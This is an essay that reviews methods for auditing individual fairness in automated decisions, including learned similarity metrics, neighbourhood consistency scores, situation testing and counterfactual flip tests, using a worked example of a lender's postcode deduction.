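All of this assumes that the auditor knows how similar any two people are. Dwork and colleagues call this one of the most challenging aspects of their proposal. They expect a regulator to impose the similarity metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They note that lenders and colleges already use rough metrics, such as credit scores and combinations of grades and test results. These are a natural place to start, though a credit score isn't much use as the standard if the applicant is claiming that the score itself is unfair.

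They also suggest asking a panel of experts, but this could take too many questions, since 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) shows how to manage with far fewer. The answers come from a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field and can recognise similar applicants without having to explain how. The arbiter can fairly easily say whether one applicant is more like a second or a third, but it is hard to put a number on the distance between two applicants and harder to keep many such numbers consistent.

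Ilvento's method picks one applicant r as a reference point. The arbiter answers easy questions until all the others are in order of their distance from r, and then gives numbers for a few people along that order, from which the method fills in the rest. The estimated distance between x and y is

estimate(x, y) = |distance(r, x) − distance(r, y)|.

By the triangle inequality, this can't be more than the true distance. Underestimates are safe because a rule that satisfies the condition with them also satisfies it with the true distances. For 1,000 applicants and an accuracy of 0.05, the arbiter would need to make roughly 10,000 easy comparisons and give 20 numbers, ignoring constant factors.

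Safe underestimates can still restrict the lender more than necessary. If r has a merit of 60, then applicants with merits of 55 and 65 are both 0.05 away from r. The estimated distance between them is therefore zero, and the lender would have to treat them identically, even though the true distance is 0.10. A second reference applicant with a merit of 70 corrects the estimate, because the two applicants are 0.15 and 0.05 away from that reference, a difference of 0.10. Ilvento uses several reference applicants and takes the largest estimate.

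These results are proofs about an idealised arbiter. The main version assumes one arbiter, or a group whose members always agree, and answers that never contradict each other. A relaxed version allows small errors and lets the arbiter declare a comparison too close to call. Ilvento expects real arbiters to disagree and would be worried if they never did. The exercise is useful partly because they would disagree about specific applicants rather than about fairness in general.

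Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, start from examples instead. They describe each person by a list of numbers φ and define

distance(1, 2) = (φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ Σ (φ₁ − φ₂),

where the matrix Σ determines how much each kind of difference counts. One of their methods, called FACE, takes groups of examples that ought to be comparable, finds the main ways in which the members of a group vary, and gives those differences no weight. The other, EXPLORE, takes pairs with the label "comparable" or "not comparable" and looks for the Σ that makes those labels most probable. FACE does better with clean groups, while EXPLORE copes better with noisy data.

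The researchers first tried the methods on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on how people use them. Ordinary embeddings place European-American names closer than African-American names to pleasant words, and men's names closer than women's names to words about careers. The researchers declared 1,200 popular New York baby names comparable with one another. EXPLORE and the largest version of FACE each removed five of seven unfair associations and kept harmless ones, such as the link between flowers and pleasantness.

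The second test used EXPLORE on census records of 48,842 people, where the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000. Training the model with the learned metric raised its consistency across sex and race from 0.865 to 0.987 and lowered its balanced accuracy from 82.9% to 79.4%. An earlier metric that didn't come from EXPLORE had achieved 0.984 and 78.9%, so the improvement was small.

In this test, the researchers used income class rather than human judgment to decide who was similar. They counted a man and a woman as comparable if they were in the same income class, and any two people in different classes as not comparable. That is a questionable standard of fairness. If an employer underpays a woman who does the same work as a man, she may fall into the lower income class, and the method then learns to treat the two as different.

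Human judgements avoid this problem, but researchers have to obtain them. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019), which concerns a tool for predicting reoffending, considers learning from people's ratings of one case at a time. People probably find it easier to compare cases, but organisations are more likely to already have ratings.

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, need only comparisons, and they allow experts to make mistakes. Each question asks whether person i is more similar to j or to k. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of comparisons,

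P(answer is j) = 1 / (1 + exp(d(i, j)² − d(i, k)²)).

If j and k are equally far from i, the expert is equally likely to pick either. The answer becomes more reliable as the difference between the two distances grows. The algorithm starts with a rough estimate of the metric and improves it step by step until it fits the answers well. Olson and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true metric as the number of people grows.

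In their experiments, they generated a "true" metric at random, simulated the experts' answers, and estimated the metric from those answers. They then trained a neural network to be fair according to the estimate and checked whether it was also fair according to the true metric. On an averaged measure of fairness, the two results differed by less than 1% in all five main tests, which included data on employment, diabetes and credit card defaults.

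The results are less reassuring for the original condition, which has to hold for every pair and so depends on the largest ratio of treatment gap to distance. For the credit card data, this ratio was 2.47 under the estimated metric and 0.95 under the true one, so the estimate made the network look worse than it was. In one test with artificial data, the estimate made the network look better than it was, giving a ratio of 13.6 when the true one was 26.1. Olson and colleagues explain that a maximum over all pairs is unstable, especially when the distances are tiny, so they prefer the average. But a good average doesn't help the person with the strongest complaint, who is likely to be in the worst pair.

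The number of questions is also a problem. For 120 artificial people, the simulated experts answered half of all possible questions, or about 840,000. At five seconds each, that would take a real expert over a thousand hours. Fewer answers might be enough in practice, and in *FairExpand*, Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025) try to spread similarity from a few known pairs to the rest of a network. The experiments show that the algorithm can recover a metric of the assumed form when one exists, but they can't show that human experts have such a metric.

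### Fleisher's four objections

Even if someone found a good metric, Fleisher doubts that it would be enough. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, and so does a tool for predicting reoffending whose makers raise everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason. The same would be true if the lender deducted six points from all eight applicants. The gap between any two applicants' scores would equal the gap in their merit, but the lender would refuse A2, B2 and B3, who are qualified.

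Defenders can answer that Dwork and colleagues never meant the condition to choose a rule by itself. Their lender also minimises its losses, and turning away good customers is expensive. This answer works for lenders, but not for the makers of a risk tool who don't bear the consequences of exaggerated scores. Fleisher knows of no one who has tried to show that similar treatment is sufficient for fairness. It seems better to concede that it isn't and add a test that looks at each person separately, such as Telukunta and Nadendla's comparison with the decisions of a fair auditor, which would find all three wrongful refusals.

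His next objection is that arbiters may share a bias. Averaging many people's judgements removes random errors but leaves any error they all make. Suppose every arbiter unconsciously regards a southerner with a merit of 64 as equivalent to a northerner with 58. The learned distance between B2 and A2 would then be 0.05, equal to the gap in their scores, and the postcode deduction would pass.

Fleisher writes that he knows of no explicit discussion of implicit bias in this research, but Ilvento suggests a check. An arbiter first decides whether a sensitive fact, such as race, should affect a particular judgement. If not, other arbiters judge the same case with that fact removed or changed, and any difference in their answers may indicate bias. Ilvento doesn't present this as a complete solution, since other details often reveal the sensitive fact. Fleisher would add group measures, which can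 show bias that is visible only across many decisions.

The third objection seems the most important. One university learns, from its past decisions, to prefer white applicants, and this preference predicts success accurately because racism on campus holds black students back. Another university adds points to black applicants' test scores to correct for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Both treat similar people similarly according to some metric. Telling them apart requires judging which uses of race are acceptable, and the condition provides no way to do that. Fleisher concludes that the condition can't be a definition of fairness, because anyone who applies it must already know a good deal about what is fair.

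The best reply is that the condition can be useful even if it isn't a definition. Once people have made the moral judgements, a metric records them in one place and the condition applies them to every pair of people, including pairs nobody considered. Fleisher finds this promising. The metric also gives the two sides something definite to argue about. If the lender claims that southern postcodes make people worse prospects, it has to write that into a public metric and defend it, and B2 can contest it.

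Finally, Fleisher argues that for some decisions no metric can exist. Bridget and Claire apply to a university with the same grades and a test score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The admissions committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320. The committee still can't decide, although it would clearly prefer the new Claire to the old one. Fleisher takes this indecision to mean that the distance between Bridget and either version of Claire is almost zero. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two versions of Claire must then be almost zero too, but the committee thinks the extra 20 points matter.

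One response is to give up the triangle inequality. Dwork and colleagues say in a footnote that their basic definition doesn't need it, though some of their proofs do. Ilvento's method also needs it. Fleisher also considers replacing distances with a partial ranking of how similar people are, which would place weaker limits on treatment.

A simpler response is that being unable to choose between two people doesn't make them similar. Bridget and Claire have quite different strengths, and if the metric puts them far apart, the triangle inequality causes no trouble. But the condition then places almost no limit on how differently the committee may treat them, even though this was the comparison the committee found hard. Fleisher's example therefore shows that a correct metric may be of little use when people are good in different ways, not that such a metric is impossible.

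### Unfair rules that pass the test

Fleisher's uniform deduction harms everyone, but Räz finds several ways someone could use the gaps in the condition to harm a particular group. Most of them start with scores that satisfy the condition and change them without moving any two further apart, so the new scores satisfy it too.

A lender can harm one group by deducting the same number of points from everyone and leaving the cut-off where it is. The deduction does the most harm to whichever group has the most people just above the cut-off. When the lender takes six points from everyone, two members of group B lose their loans and only one member of group A does. Räz accepts the objection that anyone who shifts all the scores would normally shift the cut-off by the same amount, which would leave every decision unchanged. Harming a group this way therefore requires control over both the scores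 and the cut-off, and it works only if more of that group's members happen to score just above the cut-off.

A subtler method compresses part of the scale. Starting from scores based on merit alone, the lender gives everyone between 60 and 65 a score of 60 and subtracts five points from every score above 65. A2, B2 and B3 all have 60, while A1 has 65 and B1 has 70. The average score falls by 2 points in group A and by 2.5 in group B. If the lender offers a lower interest rate to anyone with at least 64, B2 is the only person who loses it. Checking the order of the scores wouldn't expose this, because nobody has moved ahead of anyone else. It could happen by accident when an organisation sorts people into broad risk bands. Comparing group averages would reveal it here, and an auditor could also ask the lender to justify ignoring differences in that part of the scale.

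In one construction, called folding, the lender reflects scores between 60 and 65 around 60, so that 61 becomes 59 and 64 becomes 56. It subtracts ten points from scores above 65, leaves scores below 60 unchanged, and lowers the cut-off to 57.

| Applicant | Merit | Folded score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 70 | 60 | approved |
| A2 | 63 | 57 | approved |
| A3 | 57 | 57 | approved |
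| A4 | 45 | 45 | refused |
| B1 | 75 | 65 | approved |
| B2 | 64 | 56 | refused |
| B3 | 61 | 59 | approved |
| B4 | 44 | 44 | refused |

No two people's scores differ by more than their merits do, so all 28 pairs satisfy the condition. Yet B2 is now worse off than under the original rule. Three people with less merit than B2 have loans, including A3, who isn't qualified. The same weakness let B2 and B3 pass earlier, but now the lender exploits it on purpose.

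A second test can easily catch folding. Joseph and colleagues' merit ordering rules it out, and Räz likewise recommends requiring a rule to preserve order as well as distance where order matters. Folding also makes the lender's predictions less accurate, so a lender that cares about money has a reason to avoid it, though a weaker one if the fold affects only a small part of the scale.

Räz's last construction changes the metric and not the scores. Suppose the recorded facts include something unique to each person, such as a fingerprint or a complete DNA sequence, and the metric puts any two people with different records at a distance of 1. Chances of approval can't differ by more than 1, so every rule satisfies the condition. The lender could approve its friends and refuse everyone else, because no two people would count as similar.

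Dwork and colleagues respond that the lender shouldn't choose the metric. A regulator would be unlikely to accept that two applicants are completely different as borrowers because their fingerprints differ. But real metrics can have the same flaw to a lesser degree. The more personal details a metric includes, and the more weight it gives them, the fewer people count as similar to B2, and the more easily the lender can explain away A2's loan.

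## Scoring one person against their nearest neighbours

Dwork and colleagues' condition identifies pairs of people whose treatment differs too much, whereas another family of measures gives each person an individual score. An auditor finds the few people most similar to an applicant and averages the decisions they received. The applicant's neighbourhood score is the gap between their own decision and that average.

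The idea began as a way to grade a whole decision rule. Zemel and colleagues introduced a measure called consistency in 2013, and *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) lists it among the individual fairness measures. If ŷ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal,

consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ |,

where i runs over all n people and j runs over the k nearest neighbours of person i. A consistency of 1 means that everybody got the same decision as all of their neighbours. The fairness toolkit AIF360 uses five neighbours unless the user picks another number.

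The expression between the vertical bars gives a figure for one person, so an auditor can get individual figures by not averaging across people. The table lists them for the eight loan applicants, using merit to find each person's two nearest neighbours. For the lender's scores, it shows the applicant's score minus the neighbours' average, so a minus sign means the applicant scored below that average.

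| Applicant | Two nearest by merit | Gap in decisions | Gap in scores | Gap in scores without the postcode deduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | B1, B2 | 0.5 | +6.5 | +0.5 |
| A2 | B2, B3 | 0.5 | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| A3 | B3, A2 | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| A4 | B4, A3 | 0 | −2.5 | −5.5 |
| B1 | A1, B2 | 0.5 | +5 | +8 |
| B2 | A2, B3 | 1 | −4 | +2 |
| B3 | A2, B2 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| B4 | A4, A3 | 0 | −13 | −7 |

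The gaps in decisions add up to 4, so the average is 0.5 and consistency is also 0.5. B2 and A3 each have a gap of 1, the worst possible, because the lender refused each of them and approved both of that person's neighbours.

### An anomaly can be a correct decision

B2 lost the loan because of the postcode deduction. A3 lost no points and has a merit of 57, just short of the cut-off. The only thing wrong with A3's refusal is that the two most similar people are on the other side of the cut-off, which can happen to people close to any cut-off. If the lender dropped the deduction and approved B2, consistency would rise to 0.875, but A3 would still have a gap of 1.

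Using scores instead of decisions makes the results worse. A3's gap of 5 points is larger than B2's gap of 4, and B2 ranks only fifth out of eight. B1, who also lost 6 points, is 5 points above the neighbours' average and so appears to have been favoured by the lender.

This is because people differ in merit from their neighbours, so the gaps would be as large as 8 points even with no deduction, as the last column of the table shows. B1 has the most merit of anyone, so any neighbour pulls the average down. Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the part of each gap that the deduction caused, which is −6 for B2 and B4, −3 for B1 and zero for A3. B1's figure is only −3 because B2, one of B1's neighbours, also lost six points.

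This correction works, but it needs accurate merit figures. An auditor who has those can subtract each person's merit from their score and find the six missing points without using neighbours. Comparing neighbours is most useful when the auditor knows which features matter but can't measure merit reliably, and then the correction can't be used.

A high neighbourhood score therefore seems more useful for choosing which files to review than for judging whether a decision was unfair. In this example, an auditor who reviewed the two files with the highest scores would find an unjustified deduction in one and an ordinary refusal in the other.

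### What the average hides

A lender that refuses everybody has a consistency of 1. An average consistency of 0.9 could mean that most people received a different decision from one in ten of their neighbours, or that about one person in ten received a different decision from all of theirs. The second case is much worse for the people affected.

Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2025), in *Beyond Consistency*, propose measures that separate these cases. According to Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, Waller and colleagues are concerned that averaging can obscure individual fairness and that the result is sensitive to the similarity metric. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues still use consistency because it is simple, but stress that users should understand its pitfalls.

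Waller and her co-authors start from each person's own consistency,

c(i) = 1 − gap(i),

which for yes-or-no decisions is the share of neighbours who got the same decision as person i. They then choose a threshold δ, such as 0.5. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, restate two of the resulting measures:

- The Proportional Consistency Score is the share of people whose c(i) is at least δ.
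- Balanced Conditioned Consistency is the average of c(i) over everyone, except that anyone below δ counts as zero.

In the loan example with δ at 0.5, six of the eight applicants reach the threshold, so the first measure is 0.75. The second measure is 0.5, the same as ordinary consistency, because the two applicants below the threshold already had a c(i) of zero.

Zhao and Ng trained a model to predict high incomes from the Adult census records and compared each person with five neighbours. Average consistency was high, at 0.893, but 8.6% of people got a prediction that most of their neighbours didn't get (a Proportional Consistency Score of 0.914). The gap between average consistency and the balanced version implies that these people's predictions matched those of only about a quarter of their neighbours.

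Neither measure identifies the people below the threshold, but an auditor needs their c(i) to compute either one and can therefore list them. PyPI's *Individual Consistency eXplorer (icx) Python Package* offers a dashboard where users define similarity themselves, look at five summary measures, and then inspect one person alongside the people most similar to them. For B2 and A3, that last step would show which of the two has a complaint.

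### Neighbours inside and outside the protected group

Because consistency takes neighbours from any group, it can be perfect even when discrimination is at its maximum, as Žliobaitė (2015) warns in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*. Suppose a lender records only postcodes, all of group A lives in the north, and all of group B lives in the south. If the lender approves everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south, each person's nearest neighbours live in the same area and get the same decision, so consistency is 1 even though nobody in group B gets a loan.

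An older approach avoids this by looking for neighbours in both groups. In situation testing, researchers traditionally send out pairs of testers who differ only in a protected attribute and see whether they get the same treatment. In 2011, Luong and colleagues adapted it to existing records. For a member of the protected group, an auditor finds the k most similar people inside the group and the k most similar outside it, and calculates

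δ(x) = refusal rate among the neighbours inside − refusal rate among the neighbours outside.

Here δ is a result for one person, not the threshold above. A large positive value suggests that people like x do worse if they belong to the protected group. The auditor can count how many people have a δ above a chosen limit. Žliobaitė calls such measures "structural", meaning they capture the share of people discrimination affects, not the size of the effect.

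In the postcode example, δ would be 1 for every southerner. For B2 it is zero, because the two nearest members of B (B3 and B1) and the two nearest members of A (A2 and A1) all have loans. Using one or three neighbours from each group would also give zero. The formula leaves out B2's own decision, so it measures a local pattern of worse treatment, and there is no such pattern among these eight people.

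*Discrimination in machine learning algorithms* (2022) proposes a measure that puts the person's own decision back in:

D(x) = decision for x − approval rate among similar people outside the protected group.

Negative values indicate discrimination against x, and positive values may indicate favouritism. The method matches people by its own procedure and uses situation testing with 32 neighbours for comparison. If the two nearest members of group A are the matches, B2 gets −1, B1 and B4 get 0, and B3 gets +0.5.

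This result is much better because only B2 has a negative score, and A3, who isn't in the protected group, no longer raises a false alarm. But it is partly luck. If a northern member of B with a merit of 58 applied, the lender would be right to refuse them, but D would still be −0.5 because their two nearest matches would be A3, whom it refused, and A2, whom it approved. B3's +0.5 is a false alarm in the other direction, because B3 earned the loan on merit. And A5, the ninth applicant and a southern member of group A, would never be examined, despite losing the same six points as B2.

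In situation testing, the auditor must choose the distance measure. Lenders and Calders have since proposed learning it from data, but this has the problems with learned metrics described above. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), a causal version, the auditor must also choose how strong the statistical evidence has to be before trusting a person's claim.

### How the score relates to the pairwise condition

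Zhao and Ng work with predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. In their version, everyone within a fixed distance τ of person i counts as a neighbour, and each neighbour j gets the weight

wᵢⱼ = exp(−γ × distance(i, j)²),

so closer people count for more. Dividing each weight by the total gives shares pᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The neighbourhood score is the size of what they call the residual,

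score(i) = | f(i) − Σⱼ pᵢⱼ f(j) |,

where f(i) is the prediction for person i.

They prove that this score must be small if the model treats similar people similarly. Suppose that any two people within τ of each other satisfy the condition |f(i) − f(j)| ≤ L × distance(i, j). Since the shares add up to 1,

score(i) = | Σⱼ pᵢⱼ (f(i) − f(j)) | ≤ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ |f(i) − f(j)|.

The right-hand side is an average of the gaps between i and the neighbours. Each gap is at most Lτ, so their average is too, and score(i) ≤ Lτ.

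An auditor can treat a score above Lτ as proof that at least one pair breaks the condition. In the loan example, if L is 1 and everyone within six points of merit counts as an equally weighted neighbour, a gap of more than 6 points between a person's score and their neighbours' average is proof. B2 and B4 exceed this limit at 6.7 and 7 points below the average, as do A1 and A4 at 6.5 and 7 points above it. A3 is 5 points below, which the distance to A3's neighbours could explain.

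With this threshold, the neighbourhood score distinguishes B2 from A3. The only people who fall too far below their neighbours are B2 and B4, and both lost points for their postcode. The score still misses B1, because B1's only neighbour within six points is A1 and the gap is 1. The test also needs a good metric, and it has to use scores rather than decisions, because with decisions, people on either side of the cut-off break the condition anyway.

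The proof doesn't work in reverse, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. Zhao and Ng give the example of a person with a prediction of 0.5 whose two neighbours have 0 and 1. The neighbours' average is 0.5, so the person's score is zero, although both neighbours were treated very differently from them. With neighbours at 0.2 and 0.9, the score is 0.05 and the average gap is 0.35. If the three people in the first example are all one another's neighbours, the other two have scores of 0.75, so the auditor would still notice a problem. But the score of zero doesn't show that the person with 0.5 could complain just as reasonably about the neighbour with 1.

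### Training a model to have fewer anomalies

Zhao and Ng also use their score to train models, by adding a penalty to the usual objective. The penalty is λ times the average squared residual, so a larger λ pushes each person's prediction closer to the neighbours' average.

On the Adult data, the strongest penalty cut the average neighbourhood score from 0.075 to 0.014. The AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, fell only from 0.877 to 0.874. On the COMPAS data, which record whether 7,214 people reoffended within two years, the average score fell from 0.100 to 0.0002, but the AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.618. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

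Some of the improvement could have come from cancellation, so the researchers also measured the direct gaps between neighbours. These gaps shrank by 25% on Adult and 68% on COMPAS, so cancellation can't explain all of the improvement. But the neighbourhood scores fell by more, 81% on Adult and over 99% on COMPAS, so anyone who looked only at the scores would overestimate how much more similarly neighbours were treated.

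The penalty's advantage over a penalty on pairs is also modest. In one comparison on the Adult dataset, about 18% of people had a neighbourhood score above 0.005 under either method. Balanced accuracy was 73.7% with the new penalty and 73.5% with the pairwise one. An earlier method, SenSeI, reached 71.0%, with a slightly higher share of people above that score. On some other datasets, the new penalty kept noticeably more accuracy than the pairwise one, but it usually left larger neighbourhood scores.

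A penalty on the average gap can leave a few people with large gaps. Zhao and Ng gave the largest gaps more weight when predicting employees' salaries. At the same λ, the share of people whose prediction differed from their neighbours' average by more than roughly 5% fell from 7.6% to 1.3%. The typical error in the predicted salary rose from about 8,200 to 10,900. An employer using this method would reduce the number of large gaps partly by making worse predictions, and some of the people affected might reasonably prefer an accurate prediction, even if it differed from their neighbours' average.

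### Two scores that pick out different people

For a whole model, Waller's measures and the new score mostly agree. As the penalty grew, Waller's average consistency with five neighbours rose from 0.893 to 0.947 on Adult and from 0.880 to 0.990 on COMPAS.

The two scores barely agree on individuals. Zhao and Ng ranked people by each score and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Before any penalty, the correlation was 0.26 on Adult and −0.04 on COMPAS. Using ten or fifteen neighbours gave much the same result. With the penalty, the correlation on COMPAS sometimes rose, but only to about 0.2. An auditor reopening the 100 most anomalous COMPAS files would probably see a largely different set depending on which score they used.

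The two scores disagree partly because Waller's uses decisions and the other uses probabilities. The model gave one person in the Adult data a 99.99% chance of a high income. All five of their neighbours also got a positive prediction, so Waller's score shows perfect agreement. But the probabilities differed enough to put this person among the most anomalous 0.3% on the other score. Zhao and Ng attribute disagreements in the other direction to the cut-off, since probabilities of 49% and 51% are almost the same but lead to opposite decisions.

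That explanation doesn't fit the paper's own example. The person had a predicted probability of 3.8%, and none of their five neighbours got the same decision. If the cut-off was the usual 50%, each neighbour's predicted probability was at least 46 percentage points higher. Yet the person's score on the probability measure was among the lowest.

The more likely reason is that the two scores use very different neighbourhoods. Waller's uses five people. The radius in the main Adult test connects more than 5% of all pairs, so the average person in a test set of about 9,300 has over 450 neighbours. The weights hardly correct for this, because with the γ that Zhao and Ng use, someone at the edge of the radius still gets about 98% of the weight of an identical person. The "local" average is therefore close to a plain average over hundreds of people, and someone can match that average while differing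 from the five people most like them.

The smaller neighbourhood seems much more relevant to B2's complaint. People who object to a decision usually point to someone very similar who got a better one, and an average over 450 others would be a strange answer to that.

### People with no near neighbours

A fixed radius leaves some people with nobody to compare them with. Zhao and Ng count everyone as their own neighbour, so the average always exists. But an isolated person is compared only with themselves, so their score is zero whatever the model does to them. C, the only applicant to the small lender in the earlier example, would get a perfect score of zero despite the stranger's default in the file.

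Isolation affected 1.5% of people in the Adult test, 0.3% in COMPAS, and at least a quarter in WHAS, a small medical dataset for predicting deaths. Zhao and Ng say that a zero of this kind isn't evidence of fairness, and they report the share of isolated people separately. That helps readers of the overall results, but an isolated person still has no usable score.

Counting people as their own neighbours also reduces the scores of those who have only a few others nearby. With equal weights, the gap shrinks to half its size for a person with one other neighbour and to two-thirds for a person with two. In the six-point test above, B2's gap would fall from 6.7 to 5 and B4's from 7 to 3.5. Neither would then exceed the threshold, so the test would no longer prove that the lender broke the condition.

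Using a fixed number of neighbours ensures that everyone is compared with somebody, but it can bring in people who aren't similar at all. B4's second neighbour, A3, has 13 points more merit, which accounts for much of B4's 13-point gap in the table. An auditor has to choose between comparing unusual people with dissimilar people and not comparing them at all. Either way, the scores are least informative for people with unusual records, such as a recent immigrant with a short credit history. For them, it seems better to report "no suitable comparators" than a number.

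### How other applicants change the score

If A5 applies, B2's two nearest neighbours become A2, who has a loan, and A5, whom the lender refuses because of the same postcode deduction. B2's gap in decisions drops from 1 to 0.5. If two more southerners with a merit of 64 apply, the lender refuses them as well. They replace A2 and A5 as the nearest neighbours, which reduces B2's gap to zero.

B2's treatment hasn't changed, and A2 still has a loan despite having less merit. The score has improved because the lender has mistreated more people in the same way. This may be the most serious objection to treating an anomaly as an unfairness, because the measure works best for isolated mistakes and worst for a policy that affects a whole neighbourhood. The evidence set formed by A2 and B2 doesn't have this weakness.

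Zhao and Ng acknowledge that a person's score depends partly on the reference population. For a single new applicant, they suggest a fixed set of reference people, so that B2's score wouldn't change every time somebody applied. But if the lender chose its own past customers, the set would include everyone its old rule had mistreated, and B2 would look normal among them. A regulator could require a set that includes enough northerners with similar merit, but it would first have to decide that postcodes shouldn't count.

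The auditor faces the same decision when choosing the features for the distance. If people in different parts of the city count as far apart, B2's nearest neighbours are the other two southerners, B1 and B4, whose average score of 53.5 makes B2's 58 look generous. Zhao and Ng reduce this risk by removing from the features the main directions in which protected groups differ on average, but this also removes legitimate differences along those directions.

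### How many neighbours to use

With three neighbours instead of two, B2 still has a gap of 1 while A3's falls to 0.67, so B2 now stands out. But A3's gap falls only because the third neighbour is B2, whom the lender wrongly refused. If the lender corrected that mistake, A3's gap would go back up to 1.

Each neighbour matters less when k is larger, since replacing one changes a gap in decisions by at most 1/k, but the extra neighbours are less similar to the person being scored. On the COMPAS data, raising k from five to fifteen lowered the average consistency of the same predictions from 0.88 to 0.83.

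The distance formula also affects who counts as a nearest neighbour. Zemel and colleagues used Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in each feature, while Pérez-Peralta and colleagues used ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose one person differs from B2 by 3 units on each of two features, and another differs by 5 units on only one. The second person is closer by Manhattan distance (5 units, compared with 6 for the first), but the first is closer by straight-line distance (about 4.2 units, compared with 5 for the second).

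Small errors in the records can have the same effect as choosing a different k. Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, studies how much an audit can change when people's features shift slightly and the model's predictions stay the same. The key quantity is the margin, which is the distance to the nearest person outside the neighbourhood minus the distance to the farthest person inside it. If nobody's features move by more than ε, the neighbours are certain to stay the same when

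margin > 4ε.

The 4 arises because both people in a pair can move. Each distance can therefore change by 2ε, and the margin compares two distances.

With two neighbours, A3's margin is 1 point, because A2 is 6 points away and B2 is 7. A3's neighbours are certain to stay the same only if every merit figure is accurate to within a quarter of a point. Errors of just over half a point in both A2's and B2's figures could replace A2 with B2, which would cut A3's gap from 1 to 0.5 without any change in the lender's decisions. B2's margin is 3 points, which allows errors of up to three-quarters of a point. Somewhat larger errors might replace B3 with A1, but B2's gap would still be 1 because A1 also has a loan.

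Maity proposes measuring this fragility by adding small random changes to the features many times, recalculating the person's score each time, and taking the average change, which the paper calls audit volatility. This could be more useful to a person with a complaint than a single score, because the lender's easiest reply to a bad score is that slightly different neighbours would have removed the problem. A steady score would rule out that reply, but it wouldn't establish that the decision was unfair. For example, if the lender dropped the postcode deduction, A3's gap would stay at 1 with one, two or three neighbours, and refusing A3 would still be correct.

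## Changing a protected attribute and rerunning the decision

An auditor who can rerun the lender's decision rule can do a flip test by changing one fact in B2's file and seeing what decision the rule produces. The comparator is an imaginary applicant who differs from B2 only in that fact, so the auditor doesn't need to look for neighbours, and the result doesn't depend on who else applied.

Lohia, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Bias Mitigation Post-Processing for Individual and Group Fairness*, define the test for one person. Let d be the protected attribute, with d = 1 for the privileged group and d = 0 for the other group, and let x be the person's other features. The decision is biased if

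decision(x, d = 1) ≠ decision(x, d = 0).

They also define a signed bias score, which is the person's score with d = 1 minus the score with d = 0. Many audits start from the file as it stands, so the signed shift here is

shift = score as recorded − score after the change.

A negative shift means that the recorded fact cost the person points.

In the loan example, swapping A for B in the files changes nothing, because the lender never looks at anyone's group. The auditor has to change the proxy as well. Setting every postcode to north leaves group A's scores as they were and has these effects in group B:

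| Applicant | Score as recorded | Score with a northern postcode | Shift | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B1 | 69 | 75 | −6 | approved both times |
| B2 | 58 | 64 | −6 | refused, then approved |
| B3 | 61 | 61 | 0 | approved both times |
| B4 | 38 | 44 | −6 | refused both times |

The mean shift is 0 for group A and −4.5 for group B, which explains the gap between the groups' average scores. B's average is 2.25 points below A's, but it would be 2.25 points above without the deduction. The test also does not flag A3, whose neighbourhood score looked as bad as B2's, and it would flag A5, the southerner in group A whom a comparison between groups would not examine.

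If the auditor sets every postcode to south instead, A2 and B3 lose their loans. Lohia and colleagues' definition compares both versions of every file, so it would flag A2, B2 and B3. The postcode decided all three cases, but it helped two applicants and harmed one, so an auditor should report whether it helped or harmed each applicant as well as which decisions changed.

Lohia and colleagues use the test to choose which decisions to correct. When a group's approval rate is too low, one older method changes decisions at random and another changes those closest to the cut-off. Lohia and colleagues' method changes the decisions of people in the disadvantaged group who seem to lose most from belonging to it. In tests on income, credit and reoffending data, it consistently reduced the share of decisions that flip when the attribute is changed, while the two older methods sometimes increased it.

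### Why the distance from the cut-off matters

B1, B2 and B4 each lost six points, but only B2 was denied a loan as a result. A six-point deduction can change the outcome only for someone whose merit is at least 60 and below 66.

Before using a flip test in a hiring audit to find the people harmed, Barach tried measuring the share of a person's score that came from protected attributes and their proxies. This measure ignores whether the decision would change. In the loan example, B4's share would be 6/(44 + 6), or 12%, compared with 9% for B2 and 7% for B1, so B4 would rank first even though the lender would have refused B4 anyway. On the census records, the measure was worse than guessing at identifying flipped decisions, with an AUC of 0.265.

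Closeness to the cut-off isn't enough to identify a biased decision either, although Barach found that it predicted flips fairly well, with an AUC of 0.883. B3 is the closest of the eight, one point above the cut-off, but B3's postcode didn't lower the score.

The signed shift is still worth reporting for people whose decision didn't flip. If the lender also used the score to set interest rates, B1 would pay more because of the postcode, and a test of approvals alone would miss that difference.

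The cut-off can also move, in which case whether a decision flips depends on the other applicants. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which concerns recruitment software, counts how many candidates enter or leave a shortlist of fixed length when their details change. Suppose the lender had money for four loans and gave them to the applicants with the four highest scores. With the postcodes as recorded, A1, B1, A2 and B3 get loans. With every postcode set to north, B2 gets a loan and B3 loses one, even though B3's score hasn't changed.

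### What Barach's audit can detect

Barach scored each person before and after resetting sex, race and age. This method requires neither a similarity metric nor a theory of how these attributes affect people's lives. On the census data, 8.0% of decisions flipped. The size of the change in a person's score identified the flipped decisions with an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for group membership alone.

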